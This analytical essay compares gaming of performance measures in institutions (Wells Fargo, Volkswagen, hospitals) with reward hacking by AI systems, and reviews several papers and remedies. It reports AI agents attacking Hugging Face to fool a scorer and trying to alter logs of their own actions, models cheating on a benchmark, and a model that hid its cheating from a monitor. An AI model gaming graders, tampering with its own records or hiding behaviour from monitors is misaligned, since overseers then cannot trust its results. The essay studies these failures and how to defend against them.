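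| English hospitals and ambulances | Timely care | Waiting and response times | Public ratings; managers' jobs | Effort shifting, reclassification, falsification, test detection | Inspectors, auditors, a patient survey, whistle-blowers | Substantial |
| Wells Fargo | Loyal customers | Products sold | Bonuses and jobs | Unwanted sales, reclassification, falsification | Internal investigators, then a newspaper and a city's lawsuit | None clearly shown |
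| Volkswagen | Low pollution on the road | Laboratory emissions | Permission to sell cars | Test detection | Researchers tested cars on the road | None shown on the road |
| University rankings | Good education | Rank | Applicants and tuition fees | Effort shifting, selection, reclassification, falsification | A professor with public data; administrators who spotted a false claim | Little evidence either way |
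| AI laboratories | Useful models | Benchmark scores and rank | Customers and publicity | Selective reporting, tuning to the test | A rival's researchers, a leaderboard's operator, benchmark audits | Large |
| AI agents under test | The task done as intended | A grader's verdict | A pass, or reward in training | Copying answers, deceiving the scorer | Testers read the records; Hugging Face reported the attack | Real ability, but hard to measure |
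| Training experiments | Working programs | Automatic tests | Reward in training | Falsified test results | Researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses, or watched for cheating | Mostly not measured |

The training experiments differ from the rest because the researchers were looking for gaming from the start. In the other seven cases, no one detected it from the headline figure alone. In five of those, it was mostly people outside the party being evaluated who exposed the gaming. The exceptions are the universities, where insiders exposed it, and Wells Fargo, whose own investigators found it early but could not get the bank to drop its sales goals.

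Three audit measures clearly helped: Chicago's other tests, the English patient survey and the road tests of Volkswagen's cars. Wells Fargo's customer survey could have been a fourth, but employees tampered with it. In several cases, people found the gaming by checking the detailed records behind the figure, such as answer sheets or individual ambulance calls.

These counts cannot show how often gaming goes unnoticed, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed. They also cannot show whether people and AI systems game measures for the same reasons, since that requires an argument about causes.

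### Contracts with gaps

One reason to expect the same problem in organisations and AI systems is that nobody can write down everything they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an employment contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour. The ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts fall far short. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

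Most of the reasons contracts have gaps apply to reward functions too. People cannot foresee every situation, and covering the ones they can foresee takes time and money. Some things matter even though no court can verify them or, for an AI system, no grader can detect them. People also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to revise the terms when they know more. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such mistakes "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and want developers to plan for them.

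"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" asks why incomplete contracts work as well as they do. Suppose an employer pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. The woman knows that the agreement includes terms nobody wrote down, and that if she ignores them she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

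Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need to draw on norms from outside their reward functions. They don't think anyone could program in a complete list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, a robot carrying boxes should normally avoid knocking over a vase, but breaking it would be acceptable if the boxes held medical equipment for injured people, unless perhaps the vase were sacred.

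They wrote this before the current language models, which have learned from a great deal of human writing and can often identify what is expected of them. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then carried on. For a person, an unwritten term provides both knowledge of what to do and a penalty for not doing it. Today's models seem to have much of the knowledge, but it is less clear what serves as the penalty. Writing the term down can help. For example, a one-sentence reminder sharply reduced cheating by some models on CheatBench.

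### A theorem and its limits

Wang and Huang adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to try to prove that reward hacking is unavoidable. They start from three assumptions that they think no AI researcher could deny. The first is that good work has several aspects, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The second is that the system responds to its evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless. The third is that the system has limited resources to divide among the aspects.

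They also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum. Let *w*ᵢ be the value of aspect *i* to the developer and *r*ᵢ the grader's reward for it. The system's own weight on that aspect is

λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ

if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if it does not. As in the worked example at the start, λ is the share of motivation that comes from the score.

According to the theorem, the system puts less effort than is ideal into every aspect the evaluation leaves out, and the work is worth less as a result. This is because the ratio of the system's weight on an aspect to the aspect's true value is 1 − λ for the aspects left out and higher for all the others, and a system that maximises the sum moves effort from aspects with a lower ratio to those with a higher one. This part of the proof is sound, provided the ideal division of effort gives every aspect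 at least a little.

However, the theorem does not set a minimum for the loss, which could be tiny. It also depends on an assumption that Wang and Huang do not list. They say they place no restriction on how the evaluation summarises quality, but their weights rely on it scoring some aspects separately and ignoring the rest. Suppose a grader instead gave one overall mark that rose with every aspect in proportion to that aspect's value to the developer. A system that maximised this mark would do exactly what the developer wanted. Nobody is likely to build such a grader for complicated work. Still, the example agrees with Baker's finding that what matters is how the measure relates to the goal, so it is not enough to count the aspects that an evaluation covers.

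Wang and Huang suggest that developers check for problems before release by dividing the weight the system gives each aspect of performance by that aspect's true value. Developers can often calculate how strongly their own grader rewards each aspect, whereas employers can seldom do this for a contract. For example, if a grader rewards pleasing answers more than they are worth, developers can see from the ratio that the system may flatter users.

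But their rule that a ratio above 1 means too much effort is wrong. Suppose three aspects are equally valuable, half the motivation comes from the score, and the grader rewards one aspect at twice its value, another at six times and the last not at all. The ratios are 1.5, 3.5 and 0.5. With the square-root values of the worked example, the aspect with a ratio of 1.5 gets 15% of the effort instead of the third it should get, because too much effort goes to the aspect with the higher ratio. A developer should therefore compare the ratios with one another.

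### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will fall behind as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, namely whether the agent used it properly. They assume that a fixed share of the possible pairs of tools also adds something to check, such as whether one tool's output was suitable for the other. If every pair does, an agent with 10 tools has 55 things to check and one with 100 tools has 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them for the first agent and 10% for the second.

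The proof that coverage falls towards zero is correct if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are much stronger than the earlier ones. An agent with 100 tools may combine only a few of them in practice. One check on the finished work may also catch mistakes from many combinations, as when a tester runs a program to see whether it works. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the system only one direction to improve in, but this objection is weaker if the direction is a good one.

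They also claim that gaming becomes worse without limit as coverage falls. The theorem they cite, their first, does not prove this, and in their own model the opposite can happen. Take ten equally valuable aspects, with half of the motivation coming from the score and the same square-root values. If the grader rewards each aspect it covers at its true value, the loss falls from 5.1% to 3.5% when coverage drops from five aspects to one. With one aspect covered, the score attracts effort only to that aspect, while the rest of the system's motivation still spreads effort across all ten. If the grader instead concentrates the same total reward on the aspects it covers, the loss rises from 11% to 45%. The loss therefore depends on how developers set rewards as well as on how much they check.

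Their last argument, explicitly a conjecture, is that a system works within the evaluation as it stands until it reaches some level of ability, after which it gains more by making the evaluation less accurate. For a time, greater ability could then leave the developer worse off. This assumes that evaluation does not improve as systems become more able, but evaluators can use better AI too.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, which fits the conjecture but does not establish a threshold. People of ordinary ability do similar things. Wells Fargo's employees tampered with the customer survey, although Wang and Huang write that nobody has cleanly observed this kind of damage to an evaluation in human organisations.

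### Rats, opossums and dopamine

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that gaming does not require a motive like a banker's. If it did, the comparison with AI would be weak. They describe "proxy failure" in brains and animals as well as in organisations and markets. They say the pressure towards it arises whenever rewards or selection depend on a measure and it is possible to raise the measure without serving the goal.

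In some cases, people game the measure deliberately. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid people for killing rats, and later accepted the tails as proof. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began to breed rats for the reward.

Other examples involve no planning. A scientist once saw 18 newborn opossums race for 13 teats. The race favours strong infants, but also those that put more of their growth into their forearms, so a weaker infant with powerful forearms can beat a healthier one. In the brain, dopamine helps to signal what is worth doing, and addictive drugs raise that signal directly. Reinforcement learning can also produce reward hacking without planning.

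John and colleagues stress that proxy failure is usually partial, because evaluators may themselves face selection pressure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things loses money and may go bankrupt. Government departments have no equivalent check. But the check on companies can be slow. Wells Fargo survived many years of gaming. Customers could provide a similar check on AI laboratories, but only if they judge models by using them rather than by the leaderboards the laboratories compete on.

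Two of the commentaries published with the article raise problems for the comparison. George Ainslie argues that natural selection is too slow to guide everyday choices, so people's goals must themselves come from what they find rewarding. In his view, addiction uses the same reward process as any other choice and differs only because the preference is temporary. If he is right, the brain has no clear line between measure and goal. This is less of a problem for AI systems under test, because the developer can state the intended task separately from the score.

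Jonathan Bartlett objects that the article has no objective method for deciding what a system's purpose is, and that it confuses natural selection with deliberate choice. Natural selection cannot favour something useless today because it will be useful later, whereas a person can plan ahead. AI agents resemble both. Training, like natural selection, favours behaviour that has already earned a reward, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were planning ahead, since the break-in was a step towards fooling a scorer. Planning lets an agent find loopholes that trial and error would seldom find because they take many unrewarded steps to reach.

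### How people and models differ

Professional norms, reputations and legal duties can restrain people from gaming. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the software, an employee finally told the regulator about it against instructions, and a court sent Temple's former dean to prison. A model cannot be imprisoned, and the law applies to it only through its developer, which is a reason to expect more gaming from models. But people also game measures to protect their careers. Wells Fargo's bankers opened false accounts largely because they feared for their jobs, and a model has no job to lose. Models therefore lack both a restraint on gaming and a motive for it, and it is unclear which matters more.

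Gaming is more uniform among copies of an AI model than among people. Most of Chicago's teachers did not change answers, but when a model learns a shortcut, every copy has learned it. A large organisation also has some employees who will object or talk to a newspaper. Copies of one model are less likely to disagree with each other, though a few of the agents in the July attack refused to take part. However, a developer can correct the fault in every copy.

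Evaluators of AI have a clear advantage in being able to repeat the same test a thousand times, which nobody can do with a banker. For a model that cheats about half the time, 1,000 runs measure the rate to within about three percentage points. But this precision applies only to the conditions of the test. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated more than twice as often with one harness as with another, and more runs with either harness alone would not have revealed the difference.

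Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model, close a loophole and retrain, while a school cannot make its teachers forget what they have learned. But retraining can make matters worse if it punishes only the cheating that a monitor detects. OpenAI found that a model trained this way kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

The hardest difference to assess is that models may have no stable motive. A one-sentence instruction stopped most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating on CheatBench, and few employers could change their staff's behaviour so easily. This instability also means that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. It is a problem for Wang and Huang's mathematical model too, because the model treats λ as a fixed number. If a change of wording can alter how much weight a system gives the score, a developer would need to estimate λ again for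 each kind of instruction.

### Models trained on human rules

Regulations have gaps for the same reasons that contracts do, so a model trained to do well under a regulation might learn to exploit those gaps. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in 72 simulated settings. They based 32 on real rules whose loopholes were later closed by amendments, and removed the amendments to see whether a model would find the loopholes again. The other 40 settings had planted loopholes, half in realistic institutions and half in invented worlds.

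In each setting, the model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second AI model works out what actions the plan involves, simulates the result and scores it, and higher scores earn more reward. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and later plans that break the new rule earn no reward.

In one setting, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. Its plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a city further on, getting off at the connection, and taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the final stop. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed from that setting.

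| Settings | Share of loopholes found after training | Best result from searching without training |
|---|---|---|
| Real rules | 61% | 54% |
| Planted loopholes, realistic institutions | 52% | 52% |
| Planted loopholes, invented worlds | 52% | 61% |

Four other models, trained in the same way, found 46 to 52% of the loopholes in the real rules.

The untrained model did well enough to suggest that it could already write many of these plans, perhaps because it had read about the loopholes. People have discussed cheap connecting tickets online for years. The planted loopholes are a better test of discovery, and training on them gave no advantage over searching. A model trained on the real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than the models trained directly on them. But this figure is for the best of several versions saved during training, so some of the lead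 may be luck.

It is also debatable whether the model was gaming its own task. It had to find a cheap way to travel, and it did so by getting around the airline's rules, much as an accountant gets around a tax law for a client. The experiment shows that training for reward can produce such plans without anyone asking for a loophole, but not that the model would deceive its developer.

The usual safeguards did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. It often refused direct requests for loopholes but seldom refused to maximise its score. When Liu and colleagues made penalties up to 20 times as heavy, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. When asked to review its own plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. New rules often banned the wording of a plan but not the underlying trick, so the model kept finding more loopholes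 in five settings that ran for 100 rounds.

All of this happened in simulation. An AI model also judged whether each plan matched a real amendment, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of how such exploitation could arise, not an estimate of the harm it would do.

### Which remedies carry over

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews ways to make measures harder to game and the drawbacks of each. It is mostly about human organisations, and some of the remedies suit AI systems better than others.

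**Audit measures.** Manheim recommends using some measures only to find problems, without attaching rewards to them. For example, a company worried about aggressive selling could watch whether customers come back. Over time, such measures tend to become tied to rewards or penalties. Britain introduced a reading check to identify children who needed help, and it became a way to judge schools. Audit measures should work well for AI, because a developer can keep a test out of training altogether. But if the developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best audit result, the audit is tied to a reward too, even though no version was trained on it.

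**Secrecy.** People cannot aim at a measure they do not know about, but they gradually work it out from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for a measure that the evaluator uses once and then changes. A model makes so many attempts during training that it can learn to satisfy a hidden rule from the rewards alone. Secrecy is more useful for tests after training, but it can backfire there too. The ExploitGym agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they did not know how the scorer worked.

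**Randomisation.** Random checks reduce the average reward from gaming, but Manheim warns that people may find them unfair and lose motivation. Developers have less reason to worry about either when training a model. Suppose again that honest work passes 20% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a pass earns a reward of 1. If an inspector checks a random 10% of attempts, always recognises the shortcut, and replaces its reward with a penalty, honest work earns more on average when the penalty is above 7.

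Adding measures gives people less reason to neglect work that the original measure left out. But each new measure needs its own protection against gaming, and testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on every test. For AI agents, combining different kinds of evidence, such as the finished work and a record of how the agent did it, should help more than adding tests of the same kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a system partly for wider results. For example, software that labels photographs for a social network could lose reward for bad publicity. However, such results arrive late and have many causes besides the system's behaviour.

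The multitask model implies that lowering the stakes, by rewarding measurable work less, can protect work that can't be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a developer might reward speed less so that the car still makes room for other drivers. Manheim suggests setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximise, but notes that limits can become targets. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Weaker rewards preserve whatever good habits an AI model already has, but they also teach it less.

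**Human judgement.** Colleagues may notice that a programmer works fast but leaves messy code, which a count of finished tasks would miss, but they may also favour people they like. Models trained on human ratings can exploit a similar weakness. For example, long answers with emoticons helped Llama 4 on a leaderboard. Human judgement should therefore transfer best to AI systems when experts have time to check the work and their ratings are not used in training.

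**Rehearsal.** Manheim also advises evaluators to imagine how people could game a measure before they adopt it. AI developers can do this much more easily, because they can run a model against a new grader thousands of times before anything depends on the result. Liu and colleagues propose testing draft regulations in the same way, with experts checking whether each loophole is real. Those experts would also have to write the amendments, since the AI system's were often too narrow.
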